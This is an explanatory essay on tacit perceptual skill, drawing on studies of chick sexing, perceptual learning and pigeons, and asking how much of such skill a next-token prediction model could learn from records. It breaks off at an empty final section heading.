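# Can next-token prediction learn perceptual skill that was never written down?

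## What is perceptual calibration, and in what sense was it never written down?

Perceptual calibration is the learned ability to notice the features that matter in a situation and weigh them correctly. A radiologist has it for the shadows on a scan, and a baker has it for the feel of dough. People with this kind of skill often cannot describe what they are responding to, so it is not obvious how a language model, which learns by predicting text, could pick it up. But "never written down" covers several different situations, and whether a model can learn the skill may depend on which one applies.

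Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, used to tell a story about a psychiatrist who showed his students a patient having a mild fit. The class later argued over whether it was an epileptic seizure or a hystero-epileptic one, which looks similar but which doctors at the time attributed to a psychological cause. The psychiatrist said that it was a true epileptic seizure, and that he could not tell them how to recognise one but they would learn with more experience. Jha quotes the story at length in *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, and Gelwick reports in *Michael Polanyi and the Philosophy of Medicine* that Polanyi opened a 1960 address in Strasbourg with it.

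Suppose one of those students had gone home and learnt the symptoms of epilepsy by reading every book on it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, grants that textbooks teach the symptoms, but he calls this knowledge useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside, and he says that diagnosticians go on to acquire a great deal they "could not learn from books". The student would still miss some of what the psychiatrist saw, even when looking straight at it. The student would also not know how much weight to give each sign, since a twitch that means little alone may mean a lot when it occurs with a certain stillness of the face. A cue is a perceived feature on which a judgement like this depends.

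Perceptual calibration is different from probability calibration, which is what forecasters and statisticians mean by "calibration". Probability calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If three in ten fits on a ward are epileptic, a student who answers "30%" for every patient has perfect probability calibration but cannot tell which fits are epileptic.

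### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person has not stated, or cannot state. It is usually summed up in Polanyi's phrase "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains it by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Focal awareness is awareness of the thing one attends to, and subsidiary awareness is awareness of the clues one relies on while attending to something else. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the friend and relies on many details of the face. Some clues are subliminal, like the contraction of the eye muscles, and nobody can experience them directly. Others are in plain view, but a person who looks at them stops, for that moment, seeing the whole through them. A pianist who shifts his attention to his fingers, for example,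 can bring his playing to a halt.

Polanyi's examples make different points, and the differences matter for a machine that learns by reading. Recognising faces is the clearest case of a skill that was never written down, because almost any description of a face fits millions of other people, and nobody learnt to recognise a friend from a description. Driving can start from written instructions. Polanyi imagines a learner who memorises the manual, tries to carry out its instructions at the wheel, and gradually stops thinking about the text. There is also a short written rule for staying upright on a bicycle. When a bicycle moving at speed v tips by an angle α, the rider should steer towards the fall, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. Polanyi's point is that nobody learns to ride by studying this rule. A library could hold both the driver's manual and the cyclist's formula,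 and it is an open question whether a machine that read them would have the same trouble using them as a human learner.

Polanyi also relied on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which syllables they were. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result but, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960.) The subjects' knowledge was tacit, but the experimenters knew which syllables they had paired with a shock, and anyone with their list could have read off the rule. Knowledge that is tacit for the person who has it may therefore still have been recorded by a camera, in a logbook or by a bystander.

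### The argument that language is too narrow

The strongest recent statement of the sceptical view on this question is *Why the Most Valuable Things You Know Are Things You Cannot Say*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer deadneurons. The essay starts from the puzzle that people plainly acquire expert judgement, yet no expert can pass it on by explaining it. It proposes that people learn in two ways: instruction, which moves explicit rules from one person to another through language, and calibration, which builds an internal model through repeated exposure to feedback in a particular environment.

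In deadneurons's account, knowledge has four levels, ranked by how well language can convey it. Language perfectly conveys facts and explicit rules, such as the fact that water boils at 100°C at sea level. It also conveys formal models, such as net present value, to listeners who have the prerequisites. It conveys heuristics drawn from experience only in part. For example, a warning about start-up founders who talk more about their competitors than their customers tells the listener what to watch for, but the exceptions matter as much as the rule and nobody can list them. Perceptual calibration is the fourth level, and deadneurons holds that language cannot convey it at all.

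The first reason is that the skill depends on too many interacting variables to state in a usable rule. A simple rule for crossing the road needs three variables: whether a car is visible, how fast it is going and how far away it is. deadneurons estimates that an experienced pedestrian uses thirty to fifty, including the wetness of the road, the sound of the engine and whether the driver is looking at a phone. These interact, since a wet road matters more when the car is fast. Fifty variables form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, while a sentence becomes unreadable after five or six conditions. deadneurons grants that one could try to write it all out in a ten-thousand-page book, but nobody could use the book at the kerb, and it would still be incomplete because the context would keep requiring further rules.

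I don't think that arithmetic can carry so much weight.

A table of 1,225 numbers fills a few pages, and a computer could use it easily, though a pedestrian could not. The pedestrian learnt from thousands of crossings, each of which gave only a crude result, such as a safe arrival or a blast on the horn. A few thousand such results cannot determine 19,600 independent weights. Either most of the interactions do not matter, as deadneurons partly grants, or some simpler pattern generates them. In both cases, an accurate description might be much shorter than the count suggests.

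The second reason, which is harder to answer, is that novices don't perceive some of the relevant features. A novice driver, for example, fails to notice a car's slight drift within its lane, rather than noticing it and giving it the wrong weight. deadneurons concludes that nobody can transmit a model to someone who doesn't perceive the features it is defined over, because pointing to a feature in words only works for someone who can already pick it out. Polanyi had similarly argued that teaching by pointing at examples leaves a gap, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not say.

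deadneurons names lane drift, engine tone and the direction of the driver's gaze in ordinary English, and accepts that telling learners to watch the driver's eyes helps them learn faster. So many cues have written names, but there is no written account of how they appear, such as how much drift, seen from what distance, looks like a driver who has stopped paying attention.

The doubt is about which data could teach a machine the skill, not whether a machine could have it. deadneurons explains that experts can't put the skill into words because neural networks, "both biological and artificial", can approximate a complicated function without storing it in a form that anyone could read out as propositions.

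### How much interviewing recovers

A reader objected beneath the essay that people have been extracting this sort of knowledge for forty years. The reader meant cognitive task analysis, a family of interview techniques for drawing out the decisions and cues that experts omit when they describe their work. Militello (2026) looks back on more than thirty years of designing and applying it. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task, and that the method can capture complete and accurate descriptions. Both claims come from the announcement of a course in the method, so they should be treated with some caution.

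The usual explanation for the omissions is that practice has made the knowledge automatic. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared how three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck, on film with how they described it in later interviews, to find out how much their teaching had left out. Evidence suggests that the recovered material also helps learners. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis* collects cases in which instructors taught an expert's method to novices, including a method for sexing day-old chicks.

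This is a good objection to the claim that expert judgement is never put into words, but weaker support for the claim that it always is. A count of omitted decisions can include only those that somebody eventually identified, so any knowledge the interview can't reach is missing from the total as well as from the expert's answer. The method should also work better on skills like driving, which people first learn through words and later perform without thinking of them, than on skills that were never in words at all.

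Commoncog's *Why Tacit Knowledge is More Important Than Deliberate Practice* gives an example of such questioning. Its author kept asking Hieu, a gifted software lead, how he sketched good designs within minutes. Hieu said he built around the external interfaces because the risk was there. Asked why he had ignored the calendar interface, he said he had used it before. He had also ignored the inventory interface, which nobody on the team had used, because the client might change it later. The answers were all sensible, but each new one added an exception to the one before.

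The same article describes how the psychologist Gary Klein, early in his career, entered Israeli aircraft-maintenance logs into an American database, in the hope that an expert system, a program built from hand-written rules, might replace the maintenance officers. Klein could fill in 80% of the forms by formula, but he had to ask about the rest. One officer reasoned from an entry that if damage of that size had severed any lines, the repair would have taken a week or two. The plane flew again after two days, so the lines were intact. The Air Force gave up on the expert system, and Commoncog concludes that people can make tacit knowledge explicit in principle, but that doing so is too difficult to be worth a learner's effort.

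For a machine, the story may support the opposite conclusion. The officer's reasoning is entirely clear once he explains it, and it seems to use only the log and some general knowledge about repairs. The information needed for the inference was available, even though nobody had written the inference down.

Polanyi describes a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness picks the nearest matches to build a likeness of a face. This lets the witness communicate something he could never have described. Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* takes this as evidence that skilled elicitation can reach some tacit knowledge, but agrees with Polanyi that the witness still cannot say how he matches a remembered nose to a slide.

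### Four situations behind one phrase

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign probabilities to the next item (token) of a sequence, given the items before it. The items can be pieces of words, but also pieces of an image, a sound or a film. A text-only model is one whose training data contained no images, sound or other sensor data; a multimodal model learns from text together with images, sound or video. Either way, the model meets the world only through records, a record being anything about a case that reached the training data. So the useful thing to ask about an unspoken skill is what the record holds. Take the psychiatrist's ward again:

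1. No one stated the rule, but many texts bear on it. Doctors published case reports, nurses kept notes, relatives described fits in letters. None of them explained how to tell the two kinds of seizure apart, though their remarks taken together might narrow it down.
2. The expert's decisions reached the record and the cue did not. A ledger lists each patient with the psychiatrist's verdict, and there is no trace of what he saw.
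3. A sensor recorded the cue, though no one described it. A camera filmed the fits. Perhaps the file also holds the outcome, meaning what turned out to be true of the case, such as a later recording of the brain's electrical activity.
4. Neither the cue nor the outcome reached any record. The psychiatrist watched, formed a view and went on to the next bed.

The argument about the narrowness of language applies most strongly to the first situation. It barely applies to the third, because a cue captured on film doesn't have to be put into words. But Polanyi thought that even pictures fail to convey this knowledge, and that everything depends on the pupil's ability to recognise what is characteristic in them. A multimodal model would need much the same ability, and we can test for it.

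The recording also has to capture the right cue. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. An archive of still photographs would have lacked the cue Fuchs needed, even though it would have seemed to record it.

From the ledger, a model can learn how the verdicts vary with whatever else the clerk recorded, such as age or time of day. Those entries may or may not be proxies for the missing cue. An apprentice on the ward is much better off because he sees the patient and hears the verdict together. In a passage quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi thought this was how apprentices absorb rules that the master does not explicitly know.

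If nothing about a case was recorded, a model can only rely on its resemblance to cases that were. This limitation matters most in open-world problems, where nobody can list the possible situations beforehand. deadneurons makes a related complaint that when organisations replace experts with checklists, the checklists work adequately in routine cases, and the loss of expertise becomes apparent only when a case arises that the checklist writers did not foresee.

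### Four things called feedback

deadneurons insists that perceptual calibration requires exposure rich in feedback, and the essay's examples run from near misses at the kerb to medical residency. These are different kinds of feedback, and a model that predicts tokens receives another kind again.

Prediction error is the penalty a model receives for the probability it gave to the token that came next. The standard penalty is −ln p, where p is that probability. If the next word in a case note is "epileptic" and the model had given it a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22; had the model given it 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.30. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. The penalty depends only on what was written about the patient, so if the psychiatrist recorded a wrong diagnosis, a model that favoured the correct one receives a higher penalty than a model that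 favoured the wrong one.

Being told the outcome is different, because it lets learners check their guesses against what was true of the patient. A student says "epileptic", and a later brain recording shows whether that was right. Correction by a teacher compares the guess with the teacher's judgement, so it is only as good as that judgement. The psychiatrist's class got this second kind of feedback, and were told only whether they were right, not why. A better teacher can also tell students where to look.

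People can also learn from the consequences of their own actions. A pedestrian who steps out and has to run learns that the gap in traffic was too short. This feedback depends on what the learner does, so a pedestrian who waits never discovers whether the gap was long enough. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward for the result and adjusts to earn more reward.

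These distinctions are less firm for a model than for a person. Suppose a file contains the film of a fit, then the psychiatrist's verdict, then the result of the brain recording. A model that learns to predict the whole file in order is penalized for errors in predicting the verdict, which works much like a teacher's correction, and for errors in predicting the result, which works like being told the outcome. A next-token predictor therefore gets as much feedback on the truth as the record supplies. A fixed archive can even contain other people's actions and what followed from them, but not the result of an action that the model itself chose to try.

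## How do human experts acquire it, and how much of that depends on feedback?

Egg producers want to know a chick's sex on the day it hatches, because males lay no eggs, eat feed and keep the females from eating. The obvious signs, such as the comb, take about a month to appear. In the late 1920s, the Japanese found a difference that a trained person can see within hours of hatching. A chick sexer squeezes out the bird's droppings, spreads its vent open with the thumbs and a forefinger, and looks at a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right.

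Chick sexing interests philosophers and psychologists because many sexers cannot explain their decisions. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes a sexer who remembered a colleague telling him, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

### Learning on live birds

Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professional sexers, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years. None recalled seeing a simple diagram of what to look for. They had learnt by sexing live birds and having experts check their answers. They estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. At their best they averaged 99.4%, which they estimated took two to six years to reach, at about a million birds a year. The estimates differed partly because the sexers were not all describing the same milestone. They generally reached top accuracy within a year, but took several more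 to learn the rarest "types" of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

The rare types mattered because of how hatcheries paid sexers. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid 1 cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error, so a sexer had to get 35 of every 36 chicks right, or about 97.2%, to break even. A sexer with 95% accuracy would lose 0.8 cents per chick, while one with 99.4% would earn about 0.78 cents.

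Teachers corrected trainee chick sexers on bird after bird, and working sexers knew their error rates because their pay depended on them. When colleagues disagreed about a chick, they found out its sex by cutting it open and looking at its sex organs.

### A minute of instruction

Irving Biederman, a perceptual psychologist, tried on and off for almost twenty years to see the difference between male and female chick vents in a published figure of 18. The figure puts the males in the left column and the females in the right, so he had the correct answers and still could not work out what distinguished them.

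He and Shiffrar eventually took the figure to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male bead bulges and the female bead is flat or hollow. They drew a sketch of the contrast, and Carlson agreed that it was diagnostic.

They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet, in which they told readers to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above them. A swelling that was round like a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and one that was flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female.

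Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of chick sexing sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male. Nobody told them which answers were right. The participants at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading the sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Sixteen others, at Buffalo, sorted them again without reading the sheet. The five professionals also sorted the pictures.

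| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected on ordinary chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who received no sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look did not help by itself. The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between their scores on the individual pictures and the professionals' scores rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards.

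The photographs test only part of a professional's skill, so these scores don't show that a minute of reading is worth more than 24 years of practice. The figure's original author had collected rare and difficult types, which is why the right-hand column of the table reweights the scores by how often each type occurs. With a live chick, a sexer can also vary the pressure on the bead and watch its shape change, which a still photograph doesn't allow. In one photograph a hollow bead looks convex, and all five professionals called that female a male. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their trainees could match professionals on the job, where much of the skill is in the handling.

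Biederman and Shiffrar worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they tested it on, so the sheet would probably do less well on new chicks.

Still, this seriously weakens one of the standard examples of unsayable skill. The novices could already tell round from pointed, and a sentence was enough to tell them which tiny part of a confusing picture to apply that distinction to. deadneurons argued that words cannot point out a feature to someone who does not already perceive it. That argument still stands for unfamiliar features, which the study did not test.

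The sheet also leaves out some of the sexers' skill. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers have to match the rare types against remembered examples, since the features that matter in one type may be useless in another. They suggest that an album of these types, with the critical features marked, would shorten the years of learning. If they are right, pictures could preserve much of this missing skill.

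### Knowing where to look

Horsey argues that chick sexers are not psychologically special, because everyone recognises chairs and dogs quickly, accurately and without knowing how. This leaves the question of why people learn to recognise dogs without special training but not male chicks, even though they have kept poultry for thousands of years.

Horsey's answer is attention. People can learn regularities without being aware of it, but in experiments by Jiang and Chun they did so only when they attended to the relevant information. Horsey proposes that people are born with a tendency to attend to the features that distinguish animals or faces, but not to the bead. Training directs their attention to it, and they then learn unconsciously over many repetitions. This would explain how an expert can start from an explicit rule and end up with a skill he cannot describe.

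Horsey also thinks that expert recognition depends on separate cues even when it feels like taking in the whole at once. His best evidence comes from reading. In experiments by Van Orden, people who had to say whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning letters into sounds, though most readers have the impression that they recognise whole words at a glance. Birdwatchers similarly identify distant birds by a general look, which they call "jizz", but that look can depend on a single feature. Horsey describes a crowd who couldn't identify a wader by its jizz until it came closer and they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

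Horsey argues from other people's experiments and does not test the proposal on chick sexers. Horsey also describes their training as more explicit than Biederman and Shiffrar's interviews suggest, with teachers pointing out the diagnostic cues. But the two accounts agree on the main point, that Biederman had the labels without knowing where to look. If Horsey is right that attention and repetition are enough, a learner who knows where to look might not need to be told which answers are correct.

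### Practice without answers

Laboratory studies of perceptual learning, which is improvement at a perceptual task through practice, can test how much learning depends on feedback by withholding it. In *Perceptual learning without feedback in non-stationary contexts*, Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2006) showed 18 people a small patch of blurred stripes for 75 milliseconds at a time and asked whether it leaned left or right. The patch leaned 10° from vertical and was surrounded by visual noise that also leaned left or right, in a direction the experimenters switched every couple of days. Each person did 10,800 trials over nine days. Except in a few demonstration trials at the start of each day, the experimenters didn't tell participants whether their answers were right.

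The measure of success was d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. If p₁ is the proportion correct when the patch and the noise lean the same way, and p₂ the proportion correct when they lean opposite ways, then

d′ = z(p₁) + z(p₂),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and 84% correct on both kinds of trial gives about 2.

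Without feedback, d′ roughly doubled over the nine days. It averaged 1.57, compared with 1.48 for 13 people who did the same task in an earlier experiment that signaled each error, and the two groups improved at about the same speed. Feedback did reduce bias. People tended to report the lean of the background instead of the patch, and their answers matched the background on 64% of trials without feedback and 57% with it. The similarity in d′ is notable, although comparing separate experiments is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one experiment.

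How can anyone learn from answers that nobody marks? Petrov and colleagues built a model in which the learner's own answer does the marking. It has 35 detectors, each tuned to a particular tilt and width of stripe, and these never change. A decision unit adds up their activity, giving each detector a weight, and the sign of the total determines the answer. After each trial the weight on detector i changes roughly in proportion to

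aᵢ(o − ō),

where aᵢ is the detector's activity, o is the decision unit's activity and ō is the recent average of o. The rule strengthens whatever connections went with the answer. Feedback, when there is any, pushes o towards the correct answer before the weights change. Without it, o simply reflects the learner's own choice, which still moves the weights in the right direction on average if the learner is right often enough.

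The model therefore predicts that practice without feedback should fail when the task is too hard. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2010), in *Augmented Hebbian reweighting*, tested this on 24 people, whom they assigned at random to four groups of six. The computer adjusted the contrast of the stripes throughout, so that two groups stayed at 85% correct and two at 65%. Learning showed up as a fall in the contrast that people needed to stay there. After six days of practice, it had fallen by these amounts:

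| Accuracy during practice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 27.5% | 23.2% |
| 65% | 33.2% | 0.7% |

A person who is 85% accurate reinforces the right answer 85 times in every 100 trials and the wrong one 15 times, a surplus of 70. At 65% accuracy the surplus is only 30, and the stripes are also fainter. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning under those conditions may take much longer or never succeed.

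People can improve at a hard perceptual task without feedback if easy trials are mixed in. Liu, Lu and Dosher (2011), in *Mixed training at high and low accuracy levels leads to perceptual learning*, divided 36 people into six groups and gave one group a mixture of easy and hard trials without feedback. The contrast that group needed on the hard trials fell by 32.2%. In the group that practised only hard trials without feedback, it fell by 10.1%, which was not statistically significant. People seem to have learned from the easy trials which features to rely on, and then used those features on the hard ones.

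These percentages are rough because each group had only six people, and results from other tasks are less clear. In *Perceptual learning to discriminate the intensity and spatial location of nociceptive stimuli*, people got better at telling painful stimuli apart only when they received feedback, but they practised without it for just one session. In a spiral-pattern experiment in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people who received no feedback did not improve significantly, but they had missed the training blocks, so lack of practice could also explain the result. According to *Modeling trial by trial and block feedback in perceptual learning*, false feedback can abolish learning altogether, so it may be worse than no feedback.

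Another reason to be cautious about applying the stripe experiments to a hospital or a hatchery is that the participants knew from the start what "left" and "right" meant and what they were supposed to judge. Practice without feedback refined a distinction they could already make, but it could not have taught them that a chick with a bulging bead is called male.

### Pigeons and pathology slides

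Pigeons are useful here because nobody can tell them what to look for. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, trained birds to sort images of breast tissue as benign or malignant. A bird pecked at the image several times, then chose an answer by pecking a blue or yellow button. It received a food pellet if it was correct, and saw the same image again until it chose correctly if it was wrong.

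Four pigeons started with 24 full-colour microscope images and did 144 trials a day. Their accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 85% in 15 days. Levenson and colleagues then mixed in images the birds had never seen, and gave food for any answer to these so that the birds could not learn from the test. The birds got 85% of the new images right, compared with 87% of the familiar ones, so they had learnt something about the tissue and had not just memorised the slides.

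The results were worse with X-rays of the breast. Another four birds learnt to detect microcalcifications, small deposits of calcium that can accompany cancer, and over the last four days of testing they got 72% of new images right and 84% of familiar ones. The last group of four had to say whether a visible mass was benign or malignant, which is difficult even for radiologists. After 80 days two birds had reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images the group scored 50% on the first day and averaged 44% over the next four days, which showed that they had memorised the training images.

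Poor feedback cannot explain this failure, because a biopsy had settled the correct answer for every mass. But each bird trained on only 20 images, and the features that separate the two kinds of mass are extremely subtle. With so few examples, it may be easier to remember each picture than to find what the malignant ones have in common. Biederman, who had 18 labelled vents, did not even get as far as remembering them.

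Feedback also helped the pigeons adjust when familiar images changed. Levenson and colleagues tested another group of birds, which had learned slides in a single colour, on compressed versions with blurred detail. When the birds got food for any answer on the compressed slides, they averaged 79% correct on the moderately compressed ones and 73% on the heavily compressed ones, against 94% on the originals. After 15 days of getting food only for correct answers, they scored 92% and 90%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice alone, and giving food for every answer is not quite the same as giving no feedback, because it rewards mistakes.

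### Finding the feature by counting

Biederman and Shiffrar needed an expert to show them where to look. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) instead based their training on the mathematical idea that rare features are the most informative. Fingerprint examiners compare two prints and decide whether they come from the same finger. Growns and colleagues note that the limited research on examiners' existing professional training suggests that it does not work.

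Suppose a feature occurs in half of all fingerprints. If one print shows it, another from the same finger should too, but so will about half of unrelated prints, so a match favours "same finger" by only about 2 to 1. If the feature occurs in one print in a hundred, a match favours it by about 100 to 1. Smudged or partial prints weaken both figures. Anyone with a large enough collection of prints can count how often each feature occurs, without an examiner having to explain what he looks at.

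Growns and colleagues ran three experiments with 551 participants in all. The first tested novices on fingerprints and faces before and after some of them were trained. The researchers included faces to check whether any benefit was specific to prints. In the third, novices and working examiners received either fingerprint-specific or more general training. Training in rare features improved the accuracy of both novices and professionals.

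The professionals' improvement is the more interesting result, because they had already spent years looking at prints and evidently still had something to learn from counting features. This suggests that when nobody has described a skill, the missing rule may come from a source other than an expert's explanation, and that the other source is sometimes better.

### When experience teaches the wrong thing

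Many professionals have long experience and poor judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be predictable enough, with cues that are consistently related to what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those regularities.

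*Expertise* contrasts chess and poker, which meet the first condition, with stock picking, which does not, because a share's price should already reflect what the public knows. A cue can be valid without being certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards and the betting still carry information worth learning. Where the cues carry no information, feedback cannot produce skill, though it may make people very confident.

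The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments mostly by their feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt, plentiful and accurate, so people learn the right lessons from experience. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, and people can grow more confident without getting better.

A hatchery is mostly a kind learning environment, because a sexer sees a thousand chicks an hour and loses pay for errors. But Biederman and Shiffrar's sexers knew they could hide a possible mistake by calling an ambiguous chick male. Egg producers have no use for males, so presumably nobody would discover a female among them. A sexer who did this regularly would have a better record than he deserved and would learn nothing from the chicks he found hardest. The psychiatrist who forms a view of a fit and moves on to the next patient is worse off, since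 he may never learn the outcome of any case.

### What the feedback is for

How much feedback people need depends on what they can already do. If they usually get a distinction right, they may need only practice to sharpen it, and their own answers can guide that practice. People learning a distinction from scratch need something to connect what they see with what it means, which can be a teacher's correction or knowledge of the outcome. In the chick experiment, a page of instructions made that connection without any feedback.

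Learners need outside answers most for rare and difficult cases, where their own guesses are least reliable. This fits the experience of sexers, who reached 95% within months, when most birds were of common types, and then spent years learning the exceptions one by one. Outside answers are also the natural remedy for a bias like the one Petrov and colleagues measured, because such a bias can persist even as a person's perception steadily improves.

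None of these studies shows that people have to experience the consequences of their own choices. The pigeons worked for food, but because they had only two buttons, the reward gave them the same information as a label on the image. A pellet after pecking blue meant that blue was right, and no pellet meant that yellow was. A file of images with their diagnoses would contain the same information. But it would not let a learner press on the bead to see how it moves, as a sexer does with a doubtful chick.

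## What can next-token prediction learn that no one stated, and where must it stop?

A language model receives far more corrections in training than any chick sexer does. It incurs a penalty for prediction error on each token of the training text, and even a small model may train on more than a billion tokens. But the model never sees the chick, so each correction only compares its prediction with the written record. What it can learn depends on which predictions minimize the average penalty.

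### The lowest possible loss

The average penalty is called the cross-entropy loss. Measured with −log₂ p instead of −ln p, it comes out in bits, and a model that gives a 50% chance to whatever comes next loses one bit. Suppose that thousands of case notes describe a fit in the same words, and that the next word is "epileptic" in 70% of them and "hysterical" in the rest. A model that gives "epileptic" a probability of q loses, on average,

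−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q).

The loss is 1.00 bit at q = 0.5 and 1.10 bits at q = 0.9, so in this case overconfidence gives a higher loss than having no idea. The slope is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 0.88 bits.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible tokens. If token x follows context c with frequency p(x|c), and the model predicts q(x|c), then in that context

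loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the record is. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the loss added when predictions differ from the actual frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model has learnt the record's true conditional distribution, meaning how often each token follows each context.

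"True" here means true of the notes. If the doctors overdiagnosed epilepsy, the best prediction is still 70%, and more notes from the same doctors will not change that, though other kinds of record might. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models learned more from sources that the rest of their training data supported than from sources it contradicted. So a model may learn to discount a source if other training data shows that it is unreliable.

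The formula doesn't specify how a model arrives at good predictions. A table of how often each token follows each context would work, but there are too many possible contexts to list, and most of those a model is given are new. To predict well in a new context, the model has to rely on something that context shares with old ones, whether or not anyone has ever described it.

### Structure that improves prediction

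The best-known demonstration uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game transcript lists only the squares played, in order. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. The model received each square as an arbitrary symbol, with no description of the board, of which squares were neighbours or of the discs' colours.

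The model's first choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, trained a new model on the rest and tested it on complete games. The new model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

To look for the board inside the network, they then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, it misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc differently, and checked whether the network's predicted moves changed to match. The predicted legal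 moves contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with the 2.68 expected if the alteration had no effect. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

Li and colleagues could not read the board with a simpler, linear probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a linear representation in the same network by describing the board relative to the player whose turn it was. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board.

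Which moves are legal depends on where the discs are, so a network that keeps track of the discs has a lower loss, even though the training never directly rewarded it for representing the board.

Models can also piece together a fact from documents that each give only a hint. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their distances and directions from known cities at least 2,000 km away. One distance only narrows the city's location to a large circle, but a few such circles cross at a single point. When asked afterwards, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. The training documents never identified the five cities or mentioned food.

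The inference happened during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the same documents into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, and did not let it reason step by step, it essentially failed. A plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5 already had a lot of information about Paris's location, so connecting the new name to Paris improved thousands of predictions at once. The method was unreliable on harder problems. Models trained only on inputs and outputs could write down simple functions such as x + 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. Each task also had its own tidy dataset, whereas the hints in ordinary text are scattered among many irrelevant documents.

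The example closest to professional judgement comes from neuroscience. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. They tested it on 200 abstracts published in 2023. For each one, neuroscientists had written a second version with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", and the task was to pick the real one. The model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which is

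exp(average of −ln p over the tokens),

so it chose whichever text would have given it the lower loss.

The model chose correctly 63% of the time when Luo and colleagues trained it from scratch with a vocabulary fitted to neuroscience, and 63.5% when they started from a model already trained on general text. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), which introduced the test, reported an average of 81.4% for much larger models.

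Guessing would score 50%, so "expert level" is a modest standard. The neuroscientists who altered the abstracts might also have left traces in the wording. But the models did worse when they were given only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. The literature apparently contains regularities about which results tend to follow from which experiments, and a small model can learn them from prediction error alone. Both the model and the experts were reading text, though, so the test doesn't measure what a neuroscientist notices through a microscope.

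### Good predictions, narrow rules

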